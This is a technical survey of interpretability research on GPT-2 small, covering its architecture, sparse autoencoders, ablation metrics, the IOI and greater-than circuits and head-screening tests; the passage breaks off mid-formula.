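# GPT-2 small as the most thoroughly catalogued language model

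## GPT-2 small and the parts a catalogue of it must list

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released it in 2019 as the smallest version of GPT-2. All it does is take a stretch of English text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. It is tiny and old by 2026 standards, but it is probably the language model whose insides researchers have described in the most detail, judging by the amount of published work, though nobody has measured this.

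Most of that work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. The results have accumulated as catalogues: tables of attention heads, families of neurons, and dictionaries with thousands of labelled entries. To judge any of these, a reader needs some idea of what there is to list.

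### One token's way through the model

GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and it can take in up to 1,024 of them at once. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its fourteenth and last token is " to". The model looks up that token's row in an embedding table, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector of the same length that stands for the fourteenth position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

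The sentence has an earlier " to", in "went to", which starts from the same row of the table and differs only in its position vector. The information that leads the model to predict a person's name after the second " to" must therefore come from other positions, through the layers.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which all the layers use and which does no processing itself. Before each block, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

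An attention block holds twelve heads that run side by side. Write $x_i$ for the normalised stream at position $i$. Leaving out small bias terms, one head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_j = W_K x_j,\qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right),\qquad h_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first three matrices each reduce 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ maps 64 back to 768. The score $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head therefore has to attend somewhere, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a head at the final " to" puts its weight on " Mary", $W_O W_V$ determines what information the head carries from " Mary" to " to".

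Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separate from what it moves. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it moves. Researchers number heads by layer and position in the layer, both from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

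Here $\sigma$ is the GELU function, $\sigma(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed direction, adds a bias, and applies GELU. It then multiplies a second fixed direction by the result and adds the product to the stream.

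After layer 11 comes one more LayerNorm, and then the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, called logits. A softmax makes those into probabilities:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\big)$$

GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so the logit for " Mary" is the dot product of the final vector and the row the model looks up when " Mary" appears in its input.

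Every block only adds to the stream, so the stream is always an exact sum of what went into it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) starts from this fact. At the end of layer 11, the vector at " to" is the sum of one token row, one position row, 144 head outputs, 36,864 neuron outputs and some constants. Leaving out the constants, that makes 37,010 terms, and one can calculate how much each raised or lowered the score for " Mary". The final LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up cleanly only if one holds that divisor fixed. Each term also depends on the terms written before it.

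### The parts list

The sizes follow from the settings in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation and the MLP width of 3,072 given in *Step 01* of Modular's tutorial on building the model.

| Part | How many | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, reused as unembedding | 50,257 rows of 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 1,024 rows of 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention matrices (Q, K, V, O in each layer) | 48, holding 144 heads | 28,311,552 |
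| MLP matrices (in and out in each layer) | 24, holding 36,864 neurons | 56,623,104 |
| Biases, LayerNorm scales and shifts | | 121,344 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The layers contain about 85 million parameters, nearly all in 72 matrices. Published parameter counts for the model differ. OpenAI first gave 117 million, which it later said was an error. The demo notebook for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, lists 80 million, presumably because it leaves out the embeddings.

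An attention head has 196,608 weights, as many as 128 MLP neurons with 1,536 each. Even so, the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in the layers. This is a difficulty for a catalogue, since Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had had much less success understanding MLPs than attention.

The catalogue should also list the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, though they have no weights of their own. It is less clear that they should have labels, because, LayerNorm aside, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with different coordinates but identical behaviour. Rotating the neuron activations would change the model's behaviour, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. The architecture therefore gives at least some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something.

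### Why the parts are hard to label

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page leads to a public collection of the model's neurons and features. For neuron 0 of layer 0, the first neuron in the first layer, Neuronpedia shows two machine-written labels. GPT-4 Turbo's label describes words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5's describes mentions of a particular NBA player, runs of repeated numerals, and patterns like ASCII art. Neither label has a score, so the page doesn't show which is better or whether the neuron responds to all of these things.

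Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated functions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to observe this directly. They trained one network to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. It represented only the two most important properties when all five were usually present at once, but more than two when each was rarely present.

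The geometry shows why rarity matters. Five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart. If one property is present at strength 1, its two neighbours seem to be present at strength 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two at −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes them, as long as only one property is present. When two or three are present at once, the false readings add up and the scheme starts to fail. In 768 dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so the false readings can be far smaller.

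Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so few active neurons that superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so a better architecture is unlikely to produce one neuron per concept.

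### Sparse autoencoders and features

If neurons are the wrong units, one can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations after the language model itself is finished. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

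$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for activity:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each $d_i$ has length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions. A larger $\lambda$ makes fewer entries active on each token but worsens the reconstruction. The list usually has many more entries than $x$ has components. For a model with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. For GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists releases from December 2023 to November 2026.

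In these catalogues, a feature is one entry of such a dictionary, consisting of a direction $d_i$ and its strength $f_i$ on each token. In an older and looser sense, a feature is any property of the input that a model represents. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "This text is Python code" and "This text is a Bible verse". Researchers hope that the two senses pick out the same things. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

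The loss function does not reward entries for being understandable to people or for mattering to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out an advantage of ignoring the output during training, which is that an entry's effects on it can serve as an independent check. But they also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that was satisfactory.

### Ablation and loss recovered

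A label may correctly describe what a part responds to but still be wrong about what the part does. Researchers test what a part does by ablating it, which means replacing its output and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the part's average output over many texts, or its output on some other input. Zero may be a value that the later layers never received from that part in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the part.

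Ablation can also target a single connection. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) delete one neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leave it in place everywhere else. They also warn that a model may have several redundant paths to the same result, so ablating one path can have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

For an SAE the corresponding test is to run the language model with $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and measure its loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered compares this with the damage from a zero:

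$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

In an invented example, the untouched model has a loss of 3.3, zeroing the residual stream at some layer raises it to 8.3, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.4. The reconstruction avoids 4.9 of the 5.0 points of added loss, so loss recovered is 98%. The remaining 0.1 matters because it lowers the probability the model gives the correct token by about 10%, in the geometric mean.

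Now suppose that another SAE also leaves the loss at 3.4, but stands in for a single MLP whose removal raises the loss only to 3.5. This SAE harms the model's predictions just as much as the first, but scores 50%. A high score can therefore depend as much on how badly the model does without the activation as on how good the dictionary is, so scores from different places in the model are not comparable.

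### Two sets of weights

GPT-2 small attracted this work for practical reasons. Anyone can download it, and the model card for Hugging Face's *GPT-2* showed about 10 million downloads in a month. It was trained on real web text, unlike the toy networks in much early interpretability work, yet it is small enough for experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Wang used one to score hundreds of millions of possible connections in 15 seconds. The TransformerLens demo uses GPT-2 small as its example. Existing catalogues also lead researchers to produce new ones, because they need known results to check new methods against.

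OpenAI did not release WebText, the text it trained the model on. WebText was 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with Wikipedia taken out. Researchers therefore have to study the model on other text, and cannot look up how often a given phrase appeared in training.

"GPT-2 small" refers to more than one model. Most of the catalogues describe OpenAI's weights, but some describe replications from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five models with the same architecture and recipe, each from a different random seed, on the open dataset OpenWebText. Each run lasted 400,000 steps and produced 610 snapshots. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page lists the five as Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied these instead of OpenAI's weights, call them a to e.

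The replications have the same parts but compute attention scores differently. Training kept crashing because the scores grew too large for 16-bit numbers, so the Stanford team computed them at higher precision and divided them by the layer's number, counting from one. Scores in the last layer are therefore a twelfth of what the standard formula gives. The team was not happy with the fix and warned that some runs might have "structural flaws".

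Neuron and head numbers do not carry over between these models. Shuffling the neurons or heads within a layer does not change the model's output, so the number each one gets is arbitrary and depends on the starting weights. Head 10.7 in OpenAI's model and head 10.7 in Battlestar share only a layer and a number. Researchers have to use behaviour to identify any counterpart in the replications to a part of OpenAI's model.

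### What a complete account would have to do

Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a dictionary of one layer's features: people can interpret when each feature is active, people can interpret its effects, and the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. An account of a whole model must meet a stricter standard, which has four requirements.

1. It lists every part. The units need not be heads and neurons. They could be features, but then the features have to cover everything the 72 matrices do, and whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct counts as missing.
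2. Its description of each part is right on all ordinary text, and not just on the prompts or the strongest examples that suggested the description. A neuron with the label "medical text" fails if it also fires on recipes.
3. It explains the connections. There are 9,504 ways to pair a head with a head in a later layer and about 623 million ways to do the same with neurons. Nobody needs a sentence on each, but the account has to give the ones that matter and the reason why the rest do not.
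4. It can stand in for the model. Somebody should be able to replace the parts with what the account has them doing, run the result on new text, and get nearly the same predictions. Loss recovered is a weak form of this test, since it usually covers one place in the model at a time and feeds in the SAE's exact numbers. The labels that people read play no part in it: an SAE with every label wrong would score exactly the same.

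## Circuits traced for single tasks and the heads they share

The most detailed explanations of how GPT-2 small's parts work together cover one narrow task at a time. Each describes a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the task while the rest of the model contributes little.

The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it to 26 attention heads in OpenAI's weights. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field and checks six automated methods against the published heads.

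### Path patching

Across 100,000 prompts for this task, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the repeated name. Wang and colleagues use this logit difference for nearly all their measurements.

Ablating a head can show that it matters, but not which later component relies on it, because the damage spreads through all the later layers. Path patching confines the damage to one route. It needs a second prompt from the same template with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". To test whether head 8.10 influences where head 9.9 attends, one would:

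1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving 8.10 its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs and LayerNorms recompute.
3. Note the query that 9.9 would have computed in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only 9.9's query to the noted one, and measure the logit difference.

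Since the other heads stay fixed, the change can reach 9.9 only directly or through MLPs. If the logit difference falls a lot, 9.9 depends on 8.10 for its query. Wang and colleagues averaged each test over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They started with the heads that write directly to the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

### The IOI circuit, step by step

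The circuit uses seven classes of heads to solve the task, roughly by ruling out the name that occurs twice and outputting the other one.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mostly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | " and", after the first " John" | First " John" | Marks " and" as following " John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second " John" | First " John" | Signals the repeat and its position |
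| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second " John" | " and", after the first " John" | Signals the repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | " to" | Second " John" | Steers name movers away from " John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | " to" | " Mary" | Raises " Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | " to" | " Mary" | Lowers " Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | " to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

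The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second " John" to the first. The induction heads get similar information indirectly, from what the previous-token heads wrote at " and". On other text, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed the earlier " John", which here would be " and". In this circuit, the later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first " John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this pointer is built. Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns than the others in their classes and act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

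The S-inhibition heads copy this information to the final " to", where it changes the name movers' queries. They carry two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' outputs from altered prompts. An unrelated name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. A position signal that pointed to the wrong name brought it to −0.99, and reversing both signals brought it to −3.16, so that the model chose " John" almost as firmly as it normally chooses " Mary". A simple sum fits the results well:

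$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The model relies more than twice as much on the repeated name's position as on the name itself.

The name movers then put an average of 0.59 of their attention on " Mary" and copy it to the output. They copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues fed names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend in the same way but make the name a less likely output. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes. Later work, covered below, better explains one of these negative heads, 10.7.

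Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the name movers' function and the negative heads reduced the difference less. They grouped the eight strongest of these other heads as backups, though the eight behave differently. Four act much like name movers, two copy both names equally, 11.2 favors the first " John", and 9.7 attends to the second " John" and lowers its logit. The team suggests that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, but did not test this.

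### How well the 26 heads account for the task

To score the circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts. $F(C)$ is the mean logit difference with only the circuit intact, and $F(M)$ is the mean logit difference of the whole model.

- **Faithfulness** asks whether $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. The gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.
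- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same heads $K$, meaning that $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit. A circuit without the backup heads would fail when $K$ is the name movers, since the model copes with their loss and the circuit would not.
- **Minimality** asks whether each head $v$ makes a difference for at least one choice of $K$, measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$.

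The circuit passes the minimality test, though by a small margin for some heads. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference is 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best comparison gives 0.41 against 0.45, a gap of about 1% of the model's total logit difference.

Completeness is a bigger problem. The gaps were small when $K$ was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads, but a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mix classes (one contains 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2) and have no obvious interpretation. Heads outside the 26 must therefore also affect the task, at least when some of the 26 are missing.

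Faithfulness is a weak test on its own because it can favor a less complete circuit. A circuit with no backup or negative heads, and only two heads each for duplicate-token and induction, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. By this measure its 13 heads did better than the fuller circuit's 26, presumably because the omitted negative heads lower the logit difference.

All these scores were also measured with the MLPs intact. Ablating the MLP in layer 0 reverses the model's preference. Ablating any other single MLP does little, but ablating the other eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore depends on MLP computations that it does not include.

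*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides independent support for the connections. It ranks components by how much they contribute to a later head's queries, keys or values, without ablating anything. When it replaced IOI prompts with three-name prompts, the components that path patching had picked out dropped from the rankings far more than others did, so their contribution depends on the task.

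The circuit is so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents meant to discover circuits themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads and cites published work for them. The answer credits Anthropic with the discovery, which Redwood Research made, and names head 5.8 instead of 5.5, the stronger induction head.

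### Greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, give the MLPs a much larger part. Their prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. If $p_y$ is the probability of ending $y$ and the start year ends in $YY$, the score is

$$\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

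GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. For path patching, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Nearly every year in the century is later than that, so a component that favoured years after 1732 would now favour wrong answers too.

The circuit has seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. At the last token, the heads attend to the start year and write its embedding into the residual stream. MLP 8 mostly passes information to later MLPs. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first fifty years after it. When everything outside the circuit receives the altered year, the score is 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the circuit receives the altered year instead, the score falls to −36.6%. A fuller version adds heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and MLPs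 0 to 3 to trace the start year back to the input, and it scores 71.5%.

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside MLP 10. No single neuron there can compute greater-than, because the right pattern of effects on the output years changes with the start year, and a neuron's activation can only scale one fixed pattern. The ten most important neurons together give a rough version, and the top hundred or two hundred give a sharper one. It is less clear how the MLPs arrive at the right activations. The residual stream holds the years in an orderly arrangement, but removing the dimensions that show this arrangement barely changed the model's performance.

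### Acronyms and sequences

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the model should continue with "L". They used 800 invented acronyms that GPT-2 could not have memorised. On average, GPT-2 gave the right letter about nine times the probability of the most likely wrong letter.

This circuit has eight heads. Four of them, the "letter movers" (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4), attend to the capital of the current word and copy it, using the letters already written to find the right word. A weaker signal carrying the same information takes a second route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 move each word's initial to the next word, and 5.8, helped by two of the letter movers, moves it from there to the end. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced all the other heads with their averages, performance improved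 slightly. They found the MLPs irrelevant, but they tested components one at a time, and the IOI results show that MLPs can seem dispensable individually and still be necessary together.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) shows that MLPs matter when GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words or months. Removing MLP 0 reduced performance by 63% to 96%, depending on the type of sequence, and removing MLP 9 reduced it by 71% to 84%. Removing any one of the other ten did less harm, though performance on number words still fell by 49% without MLP 4, and performance on months improved slightly without MLP 5.

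### Which heads the circuits share

Among these circuits, IOI, the fuller version of greater-than, and acronyms have directly comparable head lists. Nine heads appear in two of the lists, and none appear in all three.

| Head | IOI | Greater-than | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | Feeds early MLPs at the start year | |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | | Previous-token |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | | Previous-token |
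| 5.5 | Induction | Carries the start year to the end | |
| 5.8 | Induction | | Carries the previous word's initial to the end |
| 6.9 | Induction | Carries the start year to the end | |
| 8.11 | | Carries the start year to the end | Letter mover |
| 9.9 | Name mover | | Letter mover |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | | Letter mover |

The shared heads mostly play the same role across tasks. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both tasks, and 9.9 copies whatever it attends to, whether a name or a capital letter. The roles of 5.5 and 6.9 in the greater-than task also look like ordinary induction. The prompt contains "17" twice, so an induction head at the second "17" should attend to the token after the first, which is the start year.

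Together, the three circuits include 35 of the model's 144 heads (24%) and eight of its twelve MLP layers (0 to 3 and 8 to 11). More circuits could only raise these counts. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so identifying a layer as part of a circuit explains little of what it does.

Some overlap between circuits would happen by chance. Random sets of heads the size of the IOI and acronym circuits (26 and 8) would share 1.4 heads on average, but these two circuits share five. The IOI and greater-than circuits share three, not far above the 1.8 expected by chance. So the evidence that GPT-2 small reuses heads comes mainly from one pair of tasks, both of which require copying something from earlier in the text.

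*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports greater overlap between circuits in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. It compares IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and answers a question about the colour of one item. The study used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly at Colored Objects, and it found all the components of the IOI circuit again in the larger model. When each circuit is taken to be the top 2% of heads for its task, the two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them, or 78%. By the same measure, the IOI and acronym circuits in GPT-2 small share 17%, though the two studies set different thresholds for membership.

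Merullo and colleagues then used the comparison to improve the model's performance on Colored Objects. The inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their signal across both correct and incorrect colours. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. These results are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads alone.

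Matching lists of heads can also be misleading, because one head may do several things. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split each component's weight matrices into independent directions and learned which ones a task needs. Even in the name movers, IOI relied on only a small subset of directions. Two tasks could therefore use the same head through different directions.

### Why another study needed only three heads

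In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few heads carry the IOI answer. They paired prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer changes. They ran the model on one prompt and, at the last token only, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then scored the other prompt's answer above the original one, and a set was sufficient if this happened on more than 90% of pairs.

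For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs. In OpenAI's weights, the smallest sufficient set is heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of the four S-inhibition heads, with a success rate of 90.5%. Among all 144 heads, no single head exceeds 7.3% and no pair of heads exceeds 46.6%.

This is consistent with the 26-head circuit. He and colleagues change a few heads and leave the rest of the model working, so the name movers still run and respond to the output of the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act before the last token, so the swap does not affect them. Wang and colleagues remove everything outside the circuit, so they have to keep every step. They also include heads with effects as small as 1% and backups that normally do little. Their experiment had already shown that reversing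 both signals in the four S-inhibition heads reverses the answer. He and colleagues show that three of the four are usually enough.

The count also depends on the threshold. At 95%, OpenAI's model needs four heads from the pool of 14. A small sample can easily put a borderline set on the wrong side of the threshold. When the best candidate in a model fell half a point short, testing every candidate on 100 prompts still produced a false success 38% of the time.

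The five Stanford replications each need only two heads at 90%, and in each one exactly one pair works.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weights | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 4 |
| Alias | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 |
| Battlestar | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 3 |
| Caprica | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 |
| Darkmatter | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 3 |
| Expanse | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 |

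All six models choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time, so these differences don't show up in accuracy. The gap between OpenAI's model and the others might come from its training data or procedure, but the replications' training differed only in random seed. The number of heads can also change within a single training run. At the 95% threshold, Alias goes from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of its training.

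Each replication's pair still consists of one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9 or 10, where OpenAI's model has S-inhibition heads and name movers, respectively. The same division of labour may recur under different head numbers, but testing this would require path patching in each replication. Head 10.7, for example, supports the answer in Battlestar but works against it in OpenAI's model.

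### Do circuits hold outside their templates?

Researchers find and score circuits on prompts that they write themselves. The IOI prompts come from 15 templates, filled with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. A circuit may therefore describe only what the model does on those templates. Merullo and colleagues describe a worst case in which the model handles every task in its own way, so that having a circuit for each task would be no more useful to researchers than having the model itself.

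One reply is that many of the heads do the same job on other inputs. On random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five strongest induction heads. Head 0.10 fails the corresponding test for duplicate tokens, and Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) replaced it with 0.5 when they repeated the test in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They also found many more induction and previous-token heads than the circuit includes, so the circuit contains only a sample of the model's heads of these types. When He and colleagues tested twelve templates they had written with other names, S-inhibition heads again decided the answer.

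Hanna and colleagues tested whether the greater-than circuit works on other prompts. It keeps 98.8% of performance on prompts about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it keeps only 67.8%, or 90.3% after adding MLP 7 and two more heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts later years. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a good answer, the model uses other components and repeats 32. The circuit therefore works beyond its original template, but "greater-than" overstates what it does. It seems to make years go up in response to certain phrasings.

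IOI has a similar weak point, which Wang and colleagues found by using the circuit. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name too should confuse it. They took prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives something away, and inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two events. The model then preferred " John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. Adding a sentence about John instead reduced errors to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the failure. The circuit predicted this failure on prompts that had not been used to find it, which counts in its favour. However, it does not fully explain the failure, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second " Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

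None of these tests runs a whole circuit on ordinary web text. All 15 IOI templates give two names joined by "and" and then repeat one of them, so the 87% score applies to sentences of that form.

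## A table of the 144 attention heads

The IOI, greater-than and acronym circuits include only 35 heads, because each study started from one task and worked back through the model. Many of the labels for heads outside these circuits come from screening, in which a researcher chooses a behaviour, such as attending to the preceding token, and scores all 144 heads on it. Screening is quick and doesn't require finding a circuit first.

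### Testing where a head attends

Three standard tests can use the same input, a run of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew 100 tokens from roughly the first 20,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated them to make a sequence of 200, and averaged each head's scores over 128 such sequences. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning as a sequence, so a head that reliably attends to the right token must be using repetition or position.

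A short version is "fork seven blue window fork seven blue window". The table gives invented attention weights for one head over the second half of this sequence.

| Attending token | To its first copy | To the token after its first copy | To the token just before it | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "fork" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second "seven" | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Second "blue" | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
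| Second "window" | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The induction score is the average attention to the token after the first copy:

$$\frac{0.80+0.92+0.90+0.78}{4}=0.85$$

From the second "seven", this head attends mostly to the first "blue". Since "blue" also comes next, a head that attends there and copies "blue" will predict the right token. The duplicate-token score is the average attention to the earlier copy of the current token, and the previous-token score is the average attention to the token just before the current one. Both are only 0.05 here, so this is an induction head rather than a duplicate-token or previous-token head.

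In the full test, a head that spread its attention evenly would get an induction score of about 0.007. Head 5.1 in OpenAI's weights scores 0.94. The highest previous-token score is 0.99, for 4.11, and the highest duplicate-token score is 0.70, for 0.5. Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much each head attends to its own position. Head 0.3 scores highest, at 0.97, so it moves almost no information between tokens.

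These scores don't measure what a head writes or whether a later layer uses it. They can also miss heads with blurry attention patterns. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit, but neither is in the top ten by induction score.

### Testing what a head writes

Another kind of test ignores attention and works out what a head would write if it attended to a given token. The matrix

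$$W_U\,W_O W_V\,W_E$$

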